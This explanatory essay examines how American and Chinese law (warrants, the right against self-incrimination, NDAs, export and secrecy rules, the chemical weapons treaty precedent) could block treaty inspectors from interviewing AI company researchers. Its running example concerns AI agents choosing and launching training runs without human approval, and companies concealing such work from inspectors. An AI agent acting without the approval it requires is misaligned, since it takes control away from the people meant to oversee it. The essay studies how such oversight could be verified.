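# National laws that can block treaty interviews of AI company researchers

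## Treaty interviews and the national laws they meet

In a treaty interview, inspectors acting under an international agreement question a person to check that a state is keeping the agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can already interview workers at declared nuclear sites. An agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence would extend the practice to private companies, chiefly in the United States and China, where most advanced AI research happens. The people who know what a research team did last month are employees of these companies, with contracts, confidentiality duties and legal rights.

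National law therefore matters about as much as the treaty's text. An American researcher may have a constitutional right to keep silent, and export rules may forbid her to answer a foreigner even if she wants to. A Chinese researcher may commit a crime by describing work that officials have classified. Much depends on whether the inspectors work for an international body or for the other state, on what they ask, and on the host team, the officials of the inspected state who escort them and decide what they may see.

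### What interviews could add

Many proposed AI rules concern things that an inspector can count. A training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, can need thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. Rules about how researchers work are harder to check from outside. A treaty might, for example, forbid companies to let AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing code and running experiments) do research without human supervision. But a supervised experiment and an unsupervised one can use the same chips for the same number of hours. They differ in who picked the experiment and who, if anyone, looked at it before it started.

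One far-reaching answer to this problem is "whole-lab inspection", which *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes. Inspectors from the United States and China would work on site at each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could also question employees about their work, as inspectors of banks and nuclear plants do. They might enforce rules such as a ban on AI systems starting training runs or authorising new deployments, and a limit on how long agents may work alone. According to the article, none of this needs new technology, so a slowdown is "just a question of political will".

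Even if political will produced a signed treaty, a researcher in California could still be free to say nothing, and one in China could still face prison for being candid.

Inspectors who have the logs would still have reasons to interview researchers. A log will usually show that a job started, when, and under whose account. But if an agent works through a researcher's account, the entry may look the same whether she designed the run, approved it after skimming a summary, or had no part in it. Somebody on the team knows which of these happened. Answers can also point inspectors to the logs worth reading, and contradictions between colleagues' answers are themselves evidence.

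In a hypothetical case, the United States and China have signed a treaty that forbids AI agents to choose and launch training runs without a person's approval. One team of inspectors interviews a researcher at a private AI company in San Francisco, and another does the same in Hangzhou, where the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has its headquarters. Both teams ask, "Did AI agents choose and launch training runs on your team last month?" Each team includes nationals of the other country, and an official of the host team sits in the room. Both researchers have signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which are contracts not to reveal an employer's information. A "yes" would point to a violation, and perhaps to the researcher's own part in it.

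Researchers who study verification disagree about how much such an answer would be worth. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, lists interviews of personnel as one of six layers of verification. The others are security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Much of the hardware does not exist yet, but states could begin interviews at short notice. Interviews rely on the difficulty of getting many people to tell the same lie, and many people work on these systems. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

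They also see two problems with it. A violator could confine the secret to a few vetted people, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, there will be fewer people to ask. The second problem is worst for the rule in the example, since a company that broke it thoroughly would have the fewest human witnesses. Some would remain, including managers and data centre staff.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more sceptical in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A treaty could let inspectors interview anyone in a designated group and oblige those people to tell the truth. But the inspected state can prevent interviews with anyone who saw a violation, or give sensitive work only to loyal staff. Harack and colleagues think interviews could work well where the stakes are low. Where national security is at stake, they expect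 governments to refuse because a stray answer might reveal something valuable, and they write that a robust interview mechanism "would never be agreed to".

"Never" seems too strong. Baker and colleagues propose limiting interviews to a narrow set of questions that both sides have agreed in advance, and the question in San Francisco fits that limit well because its one-word answer reveals nothing about how the company builds its models. Follow-up questions, such as which runs were involved and what the agents were testing, are harder. An inspector will think a bare "no" is worth little without those answers, but the host team will want to end the interview at about that point. Most of the secrecy laws in both countries also concern the follow-ups. Both surveys rely on arms control and expert opinion here, so how a real interview at an AI company would go is still guesswork.

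### What governments have agreed so far

By late November 2026, no international agreement on AI was known to give inspectors a right to question company staff. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024 and relies on its members' own reports and domestic oversight. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls and an outside auditor (Associated Press, "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", September 2026), but it is voluntary and has no foreign party, so it cannot give treaty inspectors any rights.

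The United States and China have so far only agreed to talk. After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that same month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing described a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

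Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is hard to reconcile with allowing Chinese inspectors into a San Francisco office.

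Before the US and China could use an AI incident channel, both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A right to interview employees would need much more support from national law than a duty to file reports.

### The chemical weapons precedent

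The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, is the main precedent for foreign inspectors in private American plants. Many chemicals with ordinary industrial uses can also go into weapons, so member states declare the plants that handle them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague sends inspectors on routine visits. The inspectors may interview plant staff in the presence of the inspected state's officials, who may object to questions they think irrelevant. A member can also request a challenge inspection of a site where it suspects a violation. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that states have left such rights unused when the violator had a great power as its patron. Congress gave the convention force inside the United States with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation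 Act of 1998, which includes warrant rules for owners who refuse entry. The parallel with AI is loose when it comes to interviews, because a chemical inspector can check an answer against a tank or a sample, while an AI inspector would often have only the company's own logs.

CWC inspectors are international civil servants, but a treaty between two rivals would probably use the parties' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that bilateral treaties did this 95% of the time. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah. They monitored what left the gate, which is much less intrusive than asking a researcher about her work. A US–China AI treaty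 on this pattern would have a Chinese government employee interview the San Francisco researcher. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

### How a treaty reaches a private employee

A treaty is a promise between states. If the United States promises that inspectors may question AI researchers and a researcher declines, the United States may be in breach, but the researcher has broken no law. To bind her and her employer, Congress would normally have to pass implementing legislation, a statute that gives the treaty's obligations legal force inside the country. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice bound the United States as a state, but that Texas courts did not have to follow it, because neither the underlying treaties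 nor any act of Congress made it binding on them. American courts can apply some treaties without such legislation, but the usual view is that a treaty cannot create a crime by itself, so a penalty for refusing an interview would need a statute.

The Constitution outranks both the treaty and the statute. An American military court convicted Clarice Covert, a civilian, of killing her husband at an air base in England. The government relied on an agreement with Britain that let such courts try the families of American servicemen there. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try her, and the lead opinion reasoned that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from constitutional limits. For the same reason, a treaty interview that violated a researcher's constitutional rights would be unconstitutional even if the treaty clearly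 provided for it.

Courts also decide how far an implementing statute reaches. Prosecutors used the CWC statute against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door and car. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly and threw out the conviction.

China also turns treaty promises into domestic rules, but its courts do not have the final say on them. Under the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, treaties may not contravene the constitution, and applying them may not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. Chinese courts do not strike down statutes as unconstitutional; the power to interpret the constitution belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The researcher in Hangzhou is therefore unlikely to be able to stop an interview in court on constitutional grounds. If the authorities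 decide that the interview threatens national security, a judge is also unlikely to overrule them in favor of the inspectors.

### Volunteering, company consent and compulsion

Which laws apply also depends on whether the researcher has to talk. If she can refuse without legal penalty, the interview is voluntary, and the rules on searches and self-incrimination hardly arise, but other laws still apply. Her NDA covers much of what she knows, and some of it may be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese inspector may count as an export to China, even if the interview takes place in the United States. The researcher in Hangzhou may also be willing to talk, but that is no defence to a charge of leaking state secrets.

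A company can also consent for its staff by opening its offices, releasing researchers from their NDAs for the interviews and telling them to cooperate. This is plausible, since AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a July 2026 appeal in which more than a thousand AI company employees asked Washington to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. Admitting Chinese inspectors would go much further than endorsing an appeal, however. The company also cannot waive rights that belong to the researcher personally, such as the right against self-incrimination, or lift the government's secrecy and export rules. A researcher who refuses to answer may lose her job, but the interview still counts as voluntary as long as the law does not punish her. She may disagree, and an American court might ask how much pressure the government had put on the company.

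A state can also pass a statute that makes it an offence to refuse to answer. Compulsion is the only way to reach people who do not want to talk, and a company that is cheating will employ some of them. A statute can override an NDA and carve exceptions out of export and secrecy laws, which neither the researcher nor the company can do. In the United States, though, compulsion conflicts with the constitutional right against self-incrimination if the San Francisco researcher started the agents herself and doing so was a crime, because a truthful "yes" could help to convict her. In Hangzhou, the state may punish the researcher under its secrecy laws for answering, so it would need to lift those laws before it could sensibly punish him for silence.

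## Consent, warrants and the Fourth Amendment

Treaty inspectors who want to question the San Francisco researcher at work must first enter her employer's building. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures" and lets judges issue warrants only on probable cause, which ordinarily means evidence that a search will turn up signs of a crime. The amendment also protects companies, and courts treat an official inspection of a private office as a search. So the inspectors need the company's consent or a warrant, unless the company is in one of a few trades that the government supervises very heavily.

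The company has the right to turn inspectors away from its building. If it lets them in, the researcher cannot keep them out, although she keeps some protection for her own bag and phone. If it refuses, the Fourth Amendment does not prevent her from meeting them elsewhere, such as in a café.

Asking a researcher a question is not a search. In *INS v. Delgado* (1984), immigration agents entered garment factories in southern California, twice with warrants and once with the employer's consent. Some stood near the exits while others went between workstations asking people about their citizenship. The Supreme Court held that the agents had not seized the whole workforce, because people could keep working and move about the factory. Treaty inspectors who had entered lawfully could probably walk around a research floor and ask questions in the same way. Keeping a researcher in a room until she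 answered would be a seizure, and whether the law can punish her for staying silent depends mostly on the Fifth Amendment.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

The modern rules began with *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). San Francisco had prosecuted Roland Camara, a tenant, for refusing to let a city inspector check his home for housing code violations. The Supreme Court decided that he had a right to insist on a warrant. Because an inspector who checks a whole district for bad wiring has no evidence against any particular flat, the Court also loosened the meaning of probable cause for inspections. A judge could approve one if the city was following reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last visit. On the same day, the Court applied the rule to business premises in *See v. City of Seattle*, where Norman See had refused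 to let the fire department into his locked warehouse.

These decisions created the administrative warrant. Before issuing one, a judge asks how the inspectors chose the site, not whether the owner has done anything wrong.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) is the closest of these cases to a treaty interview. The workplace safety statute let federal inspectors enter almost any workplace without a warrant, look around, and question employers and employees in private. The owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing firm refused to let an inspector in after learning that nobody had complained and that the firm's name had come up in the agency's selection process. The Supreme Court upheld his refusal. The agency could still enter with a warrant, which it could get just by showing that it had picked the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

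The Court has made an exception for closely regulated industries, where officials may inspect without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police checked vehicle numbers at a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen cars. The Court allowed the inspection on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, inspections without warrants must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice to expect inspections and limiting what inspectors may do.

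Some lower courts then extended the exception to many other trades, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests and show the register to any police officer who asked, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because it gave hotelkeepers no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they faced a penalty. The majority said the Court had recognised only liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards as closely regulated industries. Hotels needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but so do many other businesses, and the majority feared that treating hotels as closely regulated would make the exception the norm.

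### The dispute over the chemical weapons treaty

The CWC raised the question of how these cases apply to foreign inspectors. Before the United States signed it, the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body, commissioned a study of the constitutional problems. Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, recommended avoiding warrants wherever possible, because a judge who refused one might put the United States in breach of the treaty. The study suggested that Congress could turn the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals into a closely regulated industry, and require national security contractors to give up their Fourth Amendment rights as a condition of their contracts. Congress could also forbid courts to stop an inspection in advance, leaving companies to claim damages later.

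The Clinton administration took a more cautious line when it defended the treaty before a Senate subcommittee on September 10, 1996. In the Justice Department's testimony, *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), Richard Shiffrin said he expected most companies to consent, since the chemical industry supported the treaty. If a plant refused a routine inspection, the government would get an administrative warrant, except in an emergency. He argued that this would satisfy *Barlow's* because the treaty organisation chose plants by neutral criteria and every plant on the list knew that inspectors might come.

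For challenge inspections, Shiffrin thought an administrative warrant would be enough at a plant the United States had declared, but that the Constitution might require a criminal warrant at an undeclared site, because its owner might have nothing to do with the chemical industry. If officials lacked the evidence for a criminal warrant, the inspection would not go ahead. He believed the United States would still be in compliance, because the treaty lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access.

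In his Senate testimony, Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the exception for closely regulated industries "pernicious to the core". He argued that it lets an agency exempt itself from the Fourth Amendment by regulating an industry heavily enough, and that Congress should not encourage this even where the Supreme Court allowed it. He also argued that requiring warrants would not save the treaty, because other countries could then put up similar obstacles: "To the extent we render the Convention constitutional, it ceases to serve its purpose."

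He was too pessimistic about routine inspections. An administrative warrant takes some time and paperwork, but a government that has followed its own selection rules should get one. His dilemma is much more serious for challenge inspections, where the suspicion comes from a foreign state and the evidence may be weak or secret.

The law professor Ronald Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998), made the fullest Fourth Amendment case against the treaty. He argued that because safety inspectors with limited powers could not enter a workplace without a warrant under *Barlow's*, treaty inspectors with much broader powers needed one too. He denied that the chemical industry was closely regulated, because in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) the Supreme Court had accepted that Dow could expect privacy inside its buildings. He also objected that the treaty reached far beyond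 that industry, to soap factories and his own garage.

Rotunda also argued that searches that are easy to dodge are harder to justify. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Court struck down compulsory drug tests for political candidates in Georgia, partly because a drug user could pass by abstaining for a while. Rotunda saw the same flaw in a treaty under which inspectors could search lorries leaving a site but not private cars. A lawyer for an AI company could make a similar argument about interviews, since a company might keep the few people who know about a violation away from the inspectors. But Georgia tested people without warrants or suspicion, and the argument is much weaker once a judge has approved the inspection.

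Much of this criticism concerned the bare treaty or bills that never became law. Rotunda wanted Congress to require warrants, and it did. In April 1997, before he published, the Senate had approved ratification on condition that the president certify that the government would get a warrant before any inspection an owner refused. These would be administrative warrants for routine inspections and criminal warrants for challenge inspections. One bill then before the House allowed officials to seek a warrant but did not require them to.

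Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, criticized a clause in another early bill that would have banned injunctions, court orders that could stop an inspection before it began. The final statute instead lets a company facing a search challenge the law itself in court through expedited judicial review. Their other main point still applies because the Senate's condition made a criminal warrant compulsory, and they thought the Justice Department would seldom have enough evidence to get one for a challenge inspection.

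### What Congress enacted in 1998

The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* contains the main rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that escorts the inspectors, gives the details in *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, which covers routine visits, and *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, which covers challenge inspections.

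| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The treaty organisation's own selection | Another member state's request |
| Where it can happen | Declared plants above set quantities of chemicals | Any facility or location |
| Written notice to the company | Within six hours of the organisation's notice to Washington, or as soon as possible after that | When the government thinks fit, with the accusing state's evidence or reasons |
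| Time to consent | Four hours | Four hours |
| If the company refuses | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant |
| Length | Limits set by the treaty | 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend |

An owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". Another section makes it an offence to wilfully refuse or obstruct an inspection that the Act authorises. The two provisions are consistent if the offence applies only once officials return with a warrant, which seems the natural reading. On that reading, a company risks little by refusing at first.

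Under BIS's rules, a company that consents to an inspection agrees to give inspectors access to any area, the records they need and interviews with staff. The head of the host team decides whether a particular request is reasonable, so the company cannot refuse an interview on the grounds that an engineer is busy unless the host team agrees. Nothing in this part of the regulations obliges the engineer to answer.

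To get an administrative warrant, officials must swear that the treaty is in force, that the plant has to report its chemicals, and that the organisation chose it by the proper procedure. For many plants, a computer makes a random selection, weighted for geography and for what the organisation knows about each site. Officials must also state the purpose and dates of the visit and what the inspectors will examine. Most plants can have at most one routine inspection a year, and the two largest and least dangerous categories of plant also have a national limit of 20 inspections a year. Officials can fill in most of the statement from a form, and a judge who receives a proper statement must issue the warrant promptly.

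A challenge inspection needs probable cause to believe that someone has broken the Act, and officials must give the judge the accusing state's evidence. This is stricter than the Justice Department thought necessary in 1996, when Shiffrin expected administrative warrants for challenges at declared plants. Congress instead required criminal warrants for every challenge that an owner refuses. The strictest part of the American system is therefore a political choice, and a later Congress could choose differently for AI.

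Under the Act, inspectors may examine everything on the premises that bears on compliance, but section 304(e) bars them from several kinds of information, including research and personnel data, unless the treaty requires access. This hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, who are there to find out what is in the tanks. At an AI laboratory, inspectors would need to check the research itself, and interviewers would start with a list of who works on which team. If Congress copied section 304(e) into an AI statute, the treaty would have to name the research records and staff lists that inspectors may use, because a general promise of "access necessary for verification" would leave room for the company and the host team to dispute what it covers.

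Congress rejected the 1992 advice on contractors. Section 102 bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right in connection with the treaty as a condition of a contract or benefit, and section 308 repeats the rule for federal contractors. Rotunda had argued that such waivers were not really voluntary, while Stockton had thought they were probably lawful if they served the government's interest in the contract. Both sections apply only to the CWC. Several leading AI companies sell their models to the Defense Department, so a Congress that wanted inspectors inside those companies could require such waivers in their contracts, and the courts would have to decide whether the waivers were valid.

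Little of this has been seriously tested. Inspectors have visited chemical plants worldwide thousands of times since 1997, but by the mid-2020s no state had requested a challenge inspection anywhere. American courts also do not appear to have published a decision on a warrant for a routine inspection. That fits the 1996 prediction that refusals would be rare. It would be rash to expect the same of AI companies, because their industry has no comparable record of supporting an inspection treaty and their valuable secrets are mostly in their employees' heads.

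### Inspectors without an American appointment

John Yoo, then a law professor at Berkeley, raised a separate objection about who the inspectors are, which would remain even if they had a warrant. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints federal officers, in most important cases with the Senate's approval. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is such an officer.

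*The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (Yoo, 1998) applies this to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Inspectors choose the site, walk through the plant, read its records and interview its staff, and federal law forbids the owner to obstruct them. Their powers are similar to a police officer's, but no American official appointed them or can dismiss them, so voters who dislike what they do cannot hold anyone accountable.

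The Justice Department answered that the Appointments Clause applies only to people who already hold a position in the federal government, which a foreign chemist on a short visit does not. Yoo thought this absurd. *Buckley* had struck down the way Congress filled the Federal Election Commission, and on the department's theory Congress could have avoided the problem by giving the commission's powers to a private campaign group. The Supreme Court has since given the department's position some support. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), it described an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. A visiting inspector hardly holds such a position, though they may exercise that authority. Yoo's objection partly survives, since it still seems odd that Congress could escape the clause by giving power to outsiders.

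Yoo was writing about bills in which an American judge's approval was optional, and the 1998 Act partly addressed his concerns. The State Department must authorise every inspection. If the owner refuses consent, American officials apply for the warrant and an American judge issues it. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, and the president can reject an individual inspector without defending the decision in court. The treaty organisation still chooses the sites.

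Yoo also suggested two remedies. One was to base inspections on the owner's agreement, so that the inspectors' authority came from a contract instead of a statute. The other was to bar the inspectors' findings from criminal trials, which would separate treaty verification from law enforcement and ease the self-incrimination problem.

Courts do not appear to have ruled on Yoo's objection that foreign inspectors have no American appointment. The objection would be stronger under a treaty between the United States and China, where the inspector might be a Chinese government employee with a legal right to demand interviews in San Francisco. Hiring inspectors from third countries, a compromise that Baker and colleagues mention, would be easier to accept politically but would not resolve the objection, because a Swiss or Brazilian inspector has no American appointment either. A better solution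 would be for an American official to ask the questions while the foreign inspectors listen, suggest follow-ups and write their own report. Americans would then be conducting the search, with the foreign inspectors as observers. The Chinese government might find this unsatisfying, but it would presumably want the same arrangement for interviews in China.

### Is an AI company closely regulated?

If AI development were a closely regulated industry, inspectors might not need a warrant. The best evidence that it is one would be the new state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models). California's September 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December, and Illinois has followed with its own law.

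After *Patel*, this is probably not enough. The laws are very new, and those in California and New York rely on documents and reports rather than regular official visits. Los Angeles hotels were subject to older, more detailed rules and still kept their Fourth Amendment protection.

But an industry's newness does not by itself prevent courts from treating it as closely regulated. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which allowed inspections of mines without warrants, the Supreme Court remarked that if age were the only test, the government could never treat a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power as closely regulated. The *Patel* majority noted that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. A government lawyer would argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, and could quote the companies' own safety documents. The government's argument would be much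 stronger if Congress created a licensing system for frontier developers, with frequent inspections and published standards.

The government could argue that the treaty's own implementing statute makes the industry "closely regulated", so that inspections fall under an exception to the warrant requirement. The Justice Department hinted at a similar argument in 1996, when it counted the CWC among the regulations that the chemical industry would be subject to. Pilon objected to this as bootstrapping, and after *Patel* a court might well agree with him. The argument is hardly worth the risk, because a statute that provides for administrative warrants does not need the exception, and getting a warrant from a judge only adds some delay.

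### Choosing sites and people by neutral rules

Whether inspectors can get an administrative warrant depends on how they chose the site. For AI, the choice is fairly easy to justify because so few companies train the largest models. A treaty could require every company above some threshold of computing power to declare its laboratories, and inspectors could then visit all of them a fixed number of times a year, as American law already requires for mines. Only the dates would need to be random, to stop companies from preparing.

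Choosing whom to interview is harder, and the CWC offers little guidance. One rule would be to have a computer draw names at random from everyone with permission to launch large training runs. Suppose that 300 people in the San Francisco company have this permission, that 12 of them know about runs which AI agents launched without approval, and that inspectors interview 30. The chance of interviewing at least one of the 12 is about 72%, though that person may still lie. If the company has let only three people know, the chance falls to about 27%, but four separate draws in a year would raise it to about 72%.

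The inspectors could also sample training runs instead of people. For example, they could pick ten large runs from the company's log and interview the person whose account launched each one, along with that person's manager. This suits the question in the example much better, because each interview concerns one decision that somebody ought to remember. However, a run missing from the log can never be picked.

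Officials can include either rule in the statement they give the judge, along with the dates, the maximum number of interviews and the agreed questions. The warrant would then let inspectors reach the researcher at her desk, but it would not by itself oblige her to give evidence, because a warrant authorises officials to search.

If an AI statute copied the 1998 Act, inspectors could more easily question a team picked at random than one they had reason to suspect. Suppose a whistleblower tells the Chinese side that one team in San Francisco has been letting agents launch runs at night. Interviewing that team would no longer be neutral selection, so the inspectors would need a criminal warrant, and a judge might not grant one on a secondhand tip passed on by a rival government.

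Congress could reduce the problem by authorizing administrative warrants for suspicion-based visits to declared laboratories, as the Justice Department proposed for chemical plants. Under *Barlow's*, specific evidence of a violation can also support an administrative warrant, and the judge can require less evidence than for a criminal one. However, in *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), four justices wrote that fire investigators may use an administrative warrant to find out how a fire started but need a criminal one when their main aim is to collect evidence of arson. An AI treaty visit would therefore be legally safer if its results went to the treaty body and could not be used to prosecute the people interviewed. Random visits could also avoid the problem if they were frequent enough that a suspected team would soon be chosen anyway.

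### Researchers who work from home

Many AI researchers work from home for part of the week, and the Fourth Amendment protects homes more strongly than offices. *Camara* was about a home, so an administrative warrant for one is possible in principle. But a judge is unlikely to treat a spare bedroom as part of a laboratory just because a researcher reads experiment results there. The company also cannot consent on the researcher's behalf. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration announced in 2000 that it would not inspect home offices.

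An interviewer seldom needs to enter a researcher's home. The company can ask her to come into the office or join a video call, and its consent is enough for inspectors to see the records of what she launched, which are on its servers. If she keeps a work laptop at home, the company may own it but has no right to send inspectors in to fetch it, though it can ask her to bring it in.

A company could seriously undermine the treaty by moving forbidden work out of its declared offices and having a few trusted people run agents from home on rented computers. Routine inspections would miss this work because the homes would not be declared. To search a home without the occupant's consent, officials would realistically need a criminal warrant and evidence about that particular address. If the occupant also refused an interview, officials could get her account only under a law that compelled her to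 give evidence.

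## Compelled answers and the right against self-incrimination

To make the San Francisco researcher explain files opened under a warrant, the government needs either a subpoena (an order to testify or hand over documents) or a statute that punishes silence. Congress provided no subpoena for chemical inspections and no clear penalty for silence, and an AI statute that copied the 1998 Act would have the same gap.

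### Silence at a chemical plant

Under BIS's rules, whoever consents to an inspection must have authority to decide for the facility. That person cannot waive an engineer's right to remain silent, so an owner who agrees to staff interviews is in practice only promising to make staff available.

The closest thing to a duty to answer is section 306 of the 1998 U.S. Act, which made it unlawful for anyone to wilfully refuse an authorised inspection or "disrupt, delay, or otherwise impede" one. In August 2026, eCFR's *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings* listed penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction and up to a year in prison.

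A prosecutor could argue that an engineer who refuses to speak impedes the inspection, because interviews are part of it, but the argument looks weak. Section 304(e) extends an inspection to "all things within the premises", which is hard to read as including an engineer's memory. The inspectors can also continue without the engineer. Courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, as the Supreme Court did with the CWC's criminal provisions in *Bond*. A manager who ordered staff to stay out of the interview room would face much greater legal risk. American courts do not appear to have ruled on either situation.

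Section 502 might give the government another way to make the engineer attend. It lets federal courts order people to take "any action required by or under this Act or the Convention". Officials would have to show that the treaty requires the engineer, and not just the United States, to act, which would be difficult.

The Act gives nobody the power to issue subpoenas during an inspection. Subpoenas are available only later, under the rules for penalty hearings in BIS's *Enforcement*. If the State Department charges a company with blocking an inspection or failing to keep records, and the company asks for a hearing, an administrative law judge can summon witnesses and order them to give evidence before the hearing. A federal court can punish anyone who still refuses. But the hearing is between the State Department and the accused, and it decides whether the accused should be fined, so inspectors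 cannot use it to find out what a plant has been making.

Congress went further in the workplace safety law at issue in *Barlow's*, which lets officials subpoena an employee who declines to talk. Federal prosecutors who suspect a crime can also summon witnesses before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges. But grand jury testimony is secret, so treaty inspectors would not normally see it.

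### What the 1992 study proposed

While diplomats were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, Stockton warned that without subpoenas, the American office in charge of the treaty could learn only what people chose to tell it. The study recommended subpoenas like those the Environmental Protection Agency uses under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

An agency needs no warrant and no evidence of wrongdoing to issue such a subpoena. The inquiry must have a lawful purpose, the information must be relevant to it, and a demand for documents must be specific and not too burdensome. If the recipient refuses, the agency usually has to ask a court for an order, and the recipient is in contempt only after defying that order. The witness can therefore object before a judge, though judges seldom refuse to enforce a relevant request. Going to court also takes time, which would be awkward in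 an 84-hour challenge inspection but manageable at an AI company that inspectors visit every few months. The study's proposal would have limited the subpoenas to unclassified information.

The study paired this power with use immunity, a guarantee that prosecutors will not use compelled testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness. If a witness claimed the right against self-incrimination, the treaty office would ask the Attorney General to grant immunity. The guarantee would cover chemical weapons offences as well as unrelated state, federal and international ones. Stockton reasoned that without immunity a subpoenaed witness could still refuse to answer, which would presumably put the United States in breach of the treaty.

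The study also proposed ways to keep evidence from inspections out of criminal trials. The draft treaty obliged every member to pass criminal laws against chemical weapons, and Stockton suggested deleting that duty. If the duty stayed, the agreements covering individual plants could let a government promise not to prosecute using inspection evidence. A narrower version would exclude the evidence only from unrelated cases, such as a pollution offence an inspector happened to notice. One reason for these proposals was that judges had been more willing to uphold compulsory drug tests when the results could not go to prosecutors, and might treat inspections the same way.

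Congress adopted none of these proposals. The 1998 Act does not provide for inspection subpoenas or witness immunity, and section 404(b)(3) requires the government to share confidential business information from inspections with federal agencies that need it to enforce "this Act or any other law". Congress did bar employees of the EPA and the workplace safety agency from accompanying the inspectors, but those agencies may still receive what the inspectors learn.

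The omission would matter a great deal more at an AI company, where inspectors have no tank to sample if nobody will talk.

### Who can refuse, and when

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not compel a person "in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". Despite that wording, a witness can claim this right, called the privilege against self-incrimination, in a civil case, an agency hearing or an interview if the answer might help convict her later.

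A researcher does not have to show that a conviction is likely to claim the privilege. In *Hoffman v. United States* (1951), a man refused to tell a grand jury what he did for a living, and the Supreme Court upheld his refusal because the answer could have supplied one link in a chain of evidence against him. In *Ohio v. Reiner* (2001), the Court held that people who say they are innocent can claim the privilege too. But a witness normally has to claim it expressly. If the researcher answers a question in a voluntary interview, a court will usually treat her answer as freely given.

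Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), Randy Braswell, who owned and ran two small companies, refused to hand over their records because doing so might incriminate him. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered him to produce them because he held them on the companies' behalf, but it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he had handed them over. An employee who holds company records still cannot be forced to talk about them if her answers would incriminate her. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Court ruled that a union official did not have to say where the union's missing books were.

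With a valid subpoena, the government could get the San Francisco company's training logs, even from a researcher whom the logs incriminate, but it could not make her say whether she or an agent chose the training runs.

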